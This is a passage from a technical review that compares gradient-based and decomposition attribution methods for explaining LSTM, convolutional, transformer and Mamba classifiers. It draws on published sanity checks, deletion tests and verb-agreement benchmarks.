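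Zafar and colleagues applied the idea to four transformers on four text datasets. They compared the top quarter of tokens for a trained network with the top quarter for a copy trained from another random start, and for an untrained copy. The table gives the average overlap, the number of tokens in both selections divided by the number in either. Two random selections would overlap by about 14%.

| Method | Trained twice (%) | Trained and untrained (%) |
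|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 68 | 69 |
| Integrated gradients (length of the vector) | 56 | 50 |
| SHAP | 65 | 29 |

By this measure, SHAP distinguishes a trained classifier from an untrained one, but the gradient norm does not. However, Zafar and colleagues randomised only the top layers of the "untrained" copies and kept the pretrained language model beneath them, which already reacts more strongly to some words than to others. The gradient norm may correctly reflect those differences, but it would still be a poor guide to what the classifier had learned about sentiment.

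They also found that every method beat random order in the deletion test on the untrained copies, and they recommend using such copies as a baseline. I find this result less worrying than they do. Even in a network with random weights, some words affect the output more than others, and a faithful method should find those words however poorly the network classifies.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) reports a different result for integrated gradients. Randomising the top layer of a BERT sentiment classifier was enough to make the scores dissimilar to the originals, with a typical cosine similarity near zero. On images, the scores had kept the outlines of the picture because the method multiplies by the input.

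To reduce each word's vector of scores to one number, Kokhlikyan and colleagues added up its signed entries, while Zafar and colleagues took its length. A random top layer can turn evidence for "positive" into evidence for "negative", which reverses the signs but not the lengths. The low similarity therefore doesn't prove that different words stood out. Kokhlikyan and colleagues also used only ten texts.

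Neither study tested a text classifier built on an LSTM or a convolutional network, but Atanasova and colleagues measured human agreement for both networks with random weights. For the convolutional network on e-SNLI, the gradient norm's agreement with people fell from 60.0 to 33.9 when the weights were randomized, close to the 29.7 of a random ranking. For the LSTM, it fell only from 50.2 to 41.0. On the film reviews, it hardly changed, from 10.8 to 10.6.

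Much of the agreement between people and the LSTM's gradients does not depend on what the LSTM learned. Word position may explain it. Even in an untrained LSTM, gradients depend on position because they fade on the way back through the text, and people may mark words in some positions more often than in others. In e-SNLI, for instance, the two sentences may well receive different numbers of marks.

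## Do the rankings carry over to other models and data?

The method that did best in a published comparison may not be the best one for a different classifier. That classifier may come from another training run, differ in size, depth or architecture, do a different task, or take input other than ordinary text.

Retraining a classifier can change the scores a method gives without changing how the methods rank. For example, if retraining makes a classifier rely on "radio" instead of "Kolstad", a faithful method should give different scores, and it can still be the best method. Most studies of retraining measure only the scores.

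### Another training run

*On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025) compares pairs of speech classifiers that differ only in their random initialization. The two classifiers in a pair gave the same answer for the vast majority of recordings, but their relevance scores generally agreed poorly. Agreement was somewhat better for Zafar and colleagues' text classifiers, where the top quarters of tokens from two runs overlapped by 56 to 68%.

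Retraining changes the rankings less for some data. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) measures how much a gene's percentile rank varies between training runs, on a scale where 0 is perfect agreement and 0.278 is chance. In one analysis, the typical spread was 0.09 to 0.11 for integrated gradients and 0.12 to 0.16 for DeepSHAP, which averages DeepLIFT scores over several baselines. A gene is the same input in every sample, but a moment in a recording is not, which may explain part of the difference between gene data and speech. Text is more like speech in this respect.

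Stable scores aren't necessarily correct. In *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026), a gradient-based method ranked a transformer's inputs more consistently across three training runs than attention rollout, which combines attention weights across layers. But the complete rankings from different methods hardly correlated, so at most one method can have ranked the inputs correctly.

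*Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) separates bias caused by the explanation method from bias caused by the network. It fine-tunes ten copies of a model and checks which words and positions each method tends to score highly. If a bias came only from the network, every method would show it on the same copy. The methods differed, so at least some of them must add bias.

### From small classifiers to language models

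The most useful test of whether rankings carry over between architectures extends Poerner and colleagues' verb agreement task. In *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, Ding and Koehn (2021) trained a three-layer LSTM, a four-layer quasi-recurrent network and a sixteen-layer transformer to predict the next word. Each has between 150 and 250 million parameters.

A language model predicts a whole word, so "polling station" may make "vote" more likely without affecting whether the verb is singular or plural. To exclude such evidence, Ding and Koehn replaced each network's last layer with one that predicts only the verb's number or a pronoun's gender. An explanation passes if the noun it scores highest agrees with the prediction. Random scores pass about half the time.

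The table compares gradient × input, integrated gradients and smoothed gradients (SmoothGrad) by the percentage of explanations that passed. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over 30 copies of the input with random noise added. All three methods multiply their gradients by the word's embedding.

| Network | Method | Verbs, newspapers | Verbs, templates | Pronouns, documents | Pronouns, templates |
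|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Gradient × input | 45.2 | 30.4 | 28.8 | 40.3 |
| | Smoothed gradients | 78.0 | 95.0 | 79.9 | 98.4 |
| | Integrated gradients | 81.6 | 88.8 | 58.5 | 88.1 |
| Quasi-recurrent | Gradient × input | 46.3 | 51.1 | 66.9 | 24.2 |
| | Smoothed gradients | 57.5 | 70.7 | 50.3 | 79.0 |
| | Integrated gradients | 69.7 | 79.7 | 73.7 | 76.8 |
| Transformer | Gradient × input | 55.1 | 72.3 | 67.4 | 78.1 |
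| | Smoothed gradients | 84.2 | 89.5 | 95.6 | 99.4 |
| | Integrated gradients | 73.4 | 84.9 | 82.9 | 80.6 |

Gradient × input did worse than chance on the LSTM for all four datasets. It had found the subject 73% of the time in Poerner and colleagues' smaller LSTM, compared with 27% for a word picked at random. The newspaper sentences are harder, because each contains a noun of the wrong grammatical number and none has its verb directly after the subject. The decline may be due to the sentences, the size of the network or its training as a language model.

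These results measure plausibility, because they depend on the assumption that the network used the nouns that agree. To measure faithfulness, Ding and Koehn tested whether the scores stay the same after changes that should not affect the network's reasoning. In one test they swapped nouns, for example changing "The nun bought the son a gift because" to "The woman bought the boy a gift because". In the other they replaced the network with a shallower copy trained to imitate it. The table shows correlations between the scores before and after each change. The scores explain the correct verb or pronoun, except in the pronoun templates, where either gender is possible and they explain the feminine pronoun.

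| Network | Method | New nouns: verbs | New nouns: pronouns | Shallower copy: newspaper verbs | Shallower copy: document pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Gradient × input | 0.532 | 0.447 | 0.325 | 0.301 |
| | Smoothed gradients | 0.481 | 0.560 | 0.242 | 0.190 |
| | Integrated gradients | 0.736 | 0.735 | 0.548 | 0.256 |
| Quasi-recurrent | Gradient × input | 0.226 | 0.566 | 0.208 | 0.147 |
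| | Smoothed gradients | 0.166 | 0.184 | 0.043 | 0.010 |
| | Integrated gradients | 0.448 | 0.499 | 0.259 | 0.305 |
| Transformer | Gradient × input | 0.367 | 0.545 | 0.160 | 0.289 |
| | Smoothed gradients | 0.604 | 0.775 | 0.584 | 0.688 |
| | Integrated gradients | 0.521 | 0.542 | 0.239 | 0.219 |

Each network has twelve comparisons, including those for explanations of the opposite prediction. Smoothed gradients ranked first in all twelve on the transformer but in only one of the 24 on the two recurrent networks, where integrated gradients ranked first in 20. Someone who had tested only the transformer would have chosen the wrong method for the LSTM, at least by this measure.

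Consistency is a weak form of faithfulness, though. A method that always gave its top score to the last noun would pass both tests perfectly without using the network at all. The shallower copy may also reach the same answers in a different way, as Hao's two hand-built LSTMs did, in which case a faithful method should give different scores.

The quasi-recurrent network's best explanations were less plausible than the LSTM's on all four datasets. This is the most surprising result because the network has no hidden state feeding back into its gates, so its multiplicative path is shorter than an LSTM's and gradient-based attribution ought to be easier.

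### Another size or depth

Integrated gradients did much better on a copy of the quasi-recurrent network with one fewer layer. It passed 98.1% of the verb templates, up from 79.7%, and 97.4% of the pronoun templates, up from 76.8%. For verbs, the correlation after swapping nouns rose from 0.448 to 0.733. The copy was also trained on the larger network's predictions, so depth may not be the only cause. For the LSTM and the transformer, the best method's plausibility on the templates changed by less than four points.

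Ding and Koehn also varied the transformer's depth, width and number of attention heads. On newspaper verbs, integrated gradients worked better in deeper models and smoothed gradients in shallower ones, but the other settings showed no clear pattern. They recommend testing a method on the exact model one wants to explain.

Model size can matter even more. In *MambaLRP*'s deletion tests on four text datasets, smoothed gradients beat random scores on a Mamba model with 130 million parameters, but did worse than random in every test on models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters.

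The rankings were more stable for transformers in the 2025 verb agreement tests by Arras and colleagues. They tested a smaller and a larger version of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2, and the same method came first or tied for first in both versions of each.

Using one network to explain another is also risky. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019) trained networks with one, two or three hidden layers to imitate two malware detectors. They compared the ten features that LRP scored highest for the imitation and the original. About 70% matched for the detector of malicious Android apps and about 55% for the detector of malicious PDF files. One of the imitations had the same number of layers as the original, so a different architecture can't explain the whole mismatch.

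### Another task

In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) compared the gradient norm, gradient × input and integrated gradients on an LSTM with attention and on RoBERTa. They also tested the LSTM's attention weights. The eight datasets included film reviews, sentence pairs, medical records of over 2,000 words and artificial reasoning puzzles.

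They used a deletion test with retraining. They masked the highest-scored 10% of tokens in the whole dataset, trained a new network on the result, recalculated the scores and masked the next 10%. If accuracy fell faster than with random masking, they counted the method as faithful to some degree. Recalculating the scores deals with repeated evidence. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", masking "great" leaves "liked", and a good method should then give "liked" a high score.

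No method was consistently best, and the ranking depended on both the task and the network. Integrated gradients required about 50 times as much computation as a single gradient, and the results rarely justified the extra computation.

Retraining avoids testing a network on broken text of a kind it has never seen. But each new network may use different evidence, so the test partly measures which words are informative about the label rather than which ones the original network used. Accuracy also varied between training runs. On one of the puzzles, the LSTM averaged 68% over five runs, with a 95% confidence interval from about 49% to 77%, so a ranking from a single run would be unreliable there.

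### Malware and source code

Warnecke and colleagues' main experiment covers four security classifiers: two simple feed-forward networks, a convolutional network that detects malware from the instructions of Android apps, and an LSTM that detects vulnerabilities in C and C++ code. The researchers removed the highest-scored features and measured the area under the curve of the original class's score, so a smaller area is better. LEMNA, a relative of LIME designed for security, fits a mixture of linear models.

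| Method | LSTM: source code | Convolutional: app instructions | Feed-forward: PDF files | Feed-forward: Android apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.574 | 0.499 | 0.206 | 0.446 |
| LRP | 0.625 | 0.504 | 0.213 | 0.474 |
| Gradient | 0.856 | 0.858 | 0.213 | 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.571 | 0.919 | 0.257 | 0.580 |
| LEMNA | 0.764 | 0.983 | 0.405 | 0.656 |
| SHAP | 0.869 | 0.966 | 0.565 | 0.891 |

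Integrated gradients and LRP did well everywhere. They nearly tied on the convolutional network, as they had on Poerner and colleagues' convolutional text classifiers. The plain gradient did badly on both the convolutional network and the LSTM, but it was not multiplied by the input, so these results are not evidence against gradient × input.

LIME was among the worst methods on the convolutional network and narrowly the best on the LSTM. This does not show that LIME suits LSTMs, because the inputs also differed greatly in length. The LSTM read source code only 50 tokens at a time, whereas the convolutional network read apps with up to 520,000 instructions. LIME used 500 altered copies in both cases, far too few to estimate the separate effects of so many instructions. When the researchers ran LIME again on the same app, its 50 highest-scored instructions overlapped by only 4% on average,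 compared with 45% for the top ten in the source code.

Each architecture in this study is paired with its own kind of data, so we can't tell whether the architecture or the data caused a difference between them. Comparing the size of deletion scores doesn't resolve this, because the best attainable score differs from one model to the next. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences that compared such scores between models.

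Source code is the closest of these data to language, since the LSTM receives it as a sequence of embedded tokens. But the explanations for this classifier highlighted many semicolons, brackets and equals signs, which Warnecke and colleagues interpret as a sign of overfitting. Two methods that follow the network's internal calculations did reasonably well on all four classifiers. This may be the study's most transferable result, although the study included neither cell decomposition nor contextual decomposition.

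### Time series

With time series, researchers can give several architectures the same data and know where the evidence is. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020) uses 70 artificial datasets, most of them made by adding a constant to chosen inputs for one class and subtracting it for the other. Each example has 50 time steps of 50 numbers. Ismail and colleagues trained an ordinary LSTM, the LSTM with input-cell attention from their earlier work, a temporal convolutional network and a transformer, then applied ten attribution methods to networks with over 95% accuracy.

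The architecture affected precision and recall more than the choice of method did. On the ordinary LSTM, masking the inputs that a method scored highest did not clearly lower accuracy more than masking random inputs did. On the temporal convolutional network, accuracy fell most steeply when the masked inputs were chosen by the gradient or smoothed gradients. This supports the idea that gradients suit convolutional networks better than LSTMs, but saturated gradients can't explain why occlusion and Shapley sampling also failed on the LSTM.

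Most methods found the right time steps but gave high scores to nearly every feature in them. To correct this, the researchers masked one time step at a time and added up how much the scores changed, then did the same for single features within the important steps. They multiplied the two results to get the new score. For the gradient method on the temporal convolutional network, this raised the area under the precision–recall curve from 0.331 to 0.399 on one dataset and from 0.225 to 0.335 on another.

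This failure should matter much less for text. A word's embedding also consists of many numbers, but the word's relevance score sums the relevance of all of them, and readers rarely want to know which of 300 dimensions was responsible. Finding the important word is equivalent to finding the important step in a time series, which the methods did better. The LSTM result is harder to dismiss, although random numbers with an added constant have little in common with sentences, where a single word can decide the class.

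Two other findings apply more widely. Explanations were clear for an ordinary convolutional network that treated the series as an image, but for the temporal convolutional network they blurred the features within each time step. Knowing that a model is convolutional is therefore not enough to choose an explanation method. In most cases, the methods that made accuracy fall fastest in deletion tests also had the lowest precision and recall, which is a reason for caution about those tests.

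### Do gates and saturation explain the results on newer networks?

If gates, products and saturation explain why gradients struggle on LSTMs, the same reasoning should predict what happens in newer architectures. Mamba provides the best test. In each layer its memory follows

$$\mathbf{h}_t = A_t \mathbf{h}_{t-1} + B_t \mathbf{x}_t , \qquad \mathbf{y}_t = C_t \mathbf{h}_t ,$$

where $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ all depend on the current input. There is no tanh around the memory to saturate, but there are products everywhere, and a further gate multiplies $\mathbf{y}_t$. Near a given input, the signal and this gate each grow roughly in proportion to the input, so gradient × input counts their product twice.

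*MambaLRP* corrects these faults. It treats $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ as constants, which is the signal-take-all rule, and splits credit for the product with the output gate equally between the two factors. It also changes the rule for the activation function SiLU, which multiplies a number $z$ by $\sigma(z)$. On sentences from film reviews, the full method scored 1.978 in a deletion test where higher is better. The score fell to 0.577 without the rule for the memory, 1.721 without the rule for the gate, and 1.943 without the rule for SiLU. Products inside the memory therefore matter most, as the structural explanation predicts, and the activation function hardly matters.

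But a comparison of whole methods suggests another cause. The table shows results on short biographies, which the networks classify by medical occupation. Each figure is the area under the class score curve when the least relevant words are removed first, minus the area when the most relevant words are removed first. Figures are comparable only within a column.

| Method | 130 million parameters | 1.4 billion | 2.8 billion |
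|---|---|---|---|
| MambaLRP | 3.91 | 4.23 | 7.08 |
| LRP with a special rule only for normalisation | 2.22 | 3.46 | 5.31 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.30 | 1.07 | 1.94 |
| Smoothed gradients | 1.66 | −2.30 | −1.91 |
| Gradient × input | 0.20 | −0.63 | −1.43 |
| Random | 0.04 | −0.01 | −0.04 |

The simpler version of LRP lacks the three new rules and still does far better than gradient × input. Its special rule concerns normalisation layers, which rescale a vector to a standard size, as BERT's first step does with its embeddings. Ignoring a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the length of a vector $\mathbf{a}$ entering such a layer $N$ has no effect on the output, which means that

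$$\mathbf{a} \cdot \nabla_{\mathbf{a}}\, s_k\big(N(\mathbf{a})\big) = 0 .$$

So gradient × input assigns the layer's inputs a total of zero, however much they contributed to the class score. Transformers have normalisation layers too, but standard LSTM and convolutional text classifiers don't. This may be the main reason when gradient × input fails on a modern network. If it is, we can infer little about LSTMs from the failure.

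The best rule for a product also differs between networks. The equal split was useless on Arras and colleagues' sentiment LSTM, but for Mamba's output gate it worked better than treating one factor as constant. The gate's activation function may be the reason. LRP's coefficient for a gate is the ratio of its output to its input, which can become very large for an LSTM gate but stays between 0 and 1 for SiLU, where it equals $\sigma(z)$.

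Comparing gates with a baseline also looks promising. *MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026) measures contributions relative to a reference input and uses special rules for interactions in the memory. It scored higher than MambaLRP and integrated gradients in deletion tests on two sizes of a Mamba-based image classifier. This fits the "fun but" example, where DeepLIFT's baseline rule gave "but" credit that signal-take-all did not, though the rules that work well for images may differ from those that work well for text.

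Results on transformers offer less support for structural predictions. Arras and colleagues counted how often a verb's subject was among the two highest-scored tokens. ALTI-Logit is a decomposition method that follows the transformer's residual connections and treats attention weights as constants. The table gives percentages for the smaller version of each model.

| Method | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 |
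|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | 86.7 | 69.0 |
| LRP, constant attention | 68.8 | 73.8 | 69.0 |
| AttnLRP | 77.5 | 70.5 | 88.4 |
| Size of the gradient | 77.5 | 59.2 | 28.3 |
| Gradient × input | 29.2 | 26.2 | 36.5 |
| Random | 8.0 | 27.7 | 24.1 |

All three models multiply signals by attention weights and normalise their activations. Even so, the size of the gradient ties for first place on BERT and is barely better than random on Llama. Decomposition methods perform more consistently, but the best one changes from model to model. Knowing the type of architecture is evidently not enough to predict how the methods will rank.

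Gradient × input remains in use despite these results. According to *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), researchers who study the internal parts of language models rediscovered it under the name "attribution patching".

Another response is to fit the method to the model. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) remove parts of the input, observe the effect on a language model's output, and learn how much weight to give each attention head when predicting that effect. The learned method matches approaches that need many removals for every text, whereas averaging the heads is unreliable. This method doesn't depend on a ranking carrying over from another model, but its scores can only be as faithful as the removals used to learn the weights.

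For xLSTM, which Arras and colleagues only suggested for future tests, the question is still open.

### Where LSTMs and convolutions remain

Recent work still uses LSTMs, often as one component of a larger system. The temporal graph networks in *Explaining Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Feature-induced Information Flow* contain LSTM cells. In *What You Read is What You Classify* (2026), a small bidirectional LSTM with two layers of 40 units produces the explanation by reading a text-like sequence and giving every token a value between 0 and 1 for each class.

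Newer recurrent models still use convolution. *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* describes both Mamba and Griffin as combining a short convolution over neighbouring tokens, a recurrent memory and a multiplicative gate. An attribution method for these models has to handle all three in the same block.
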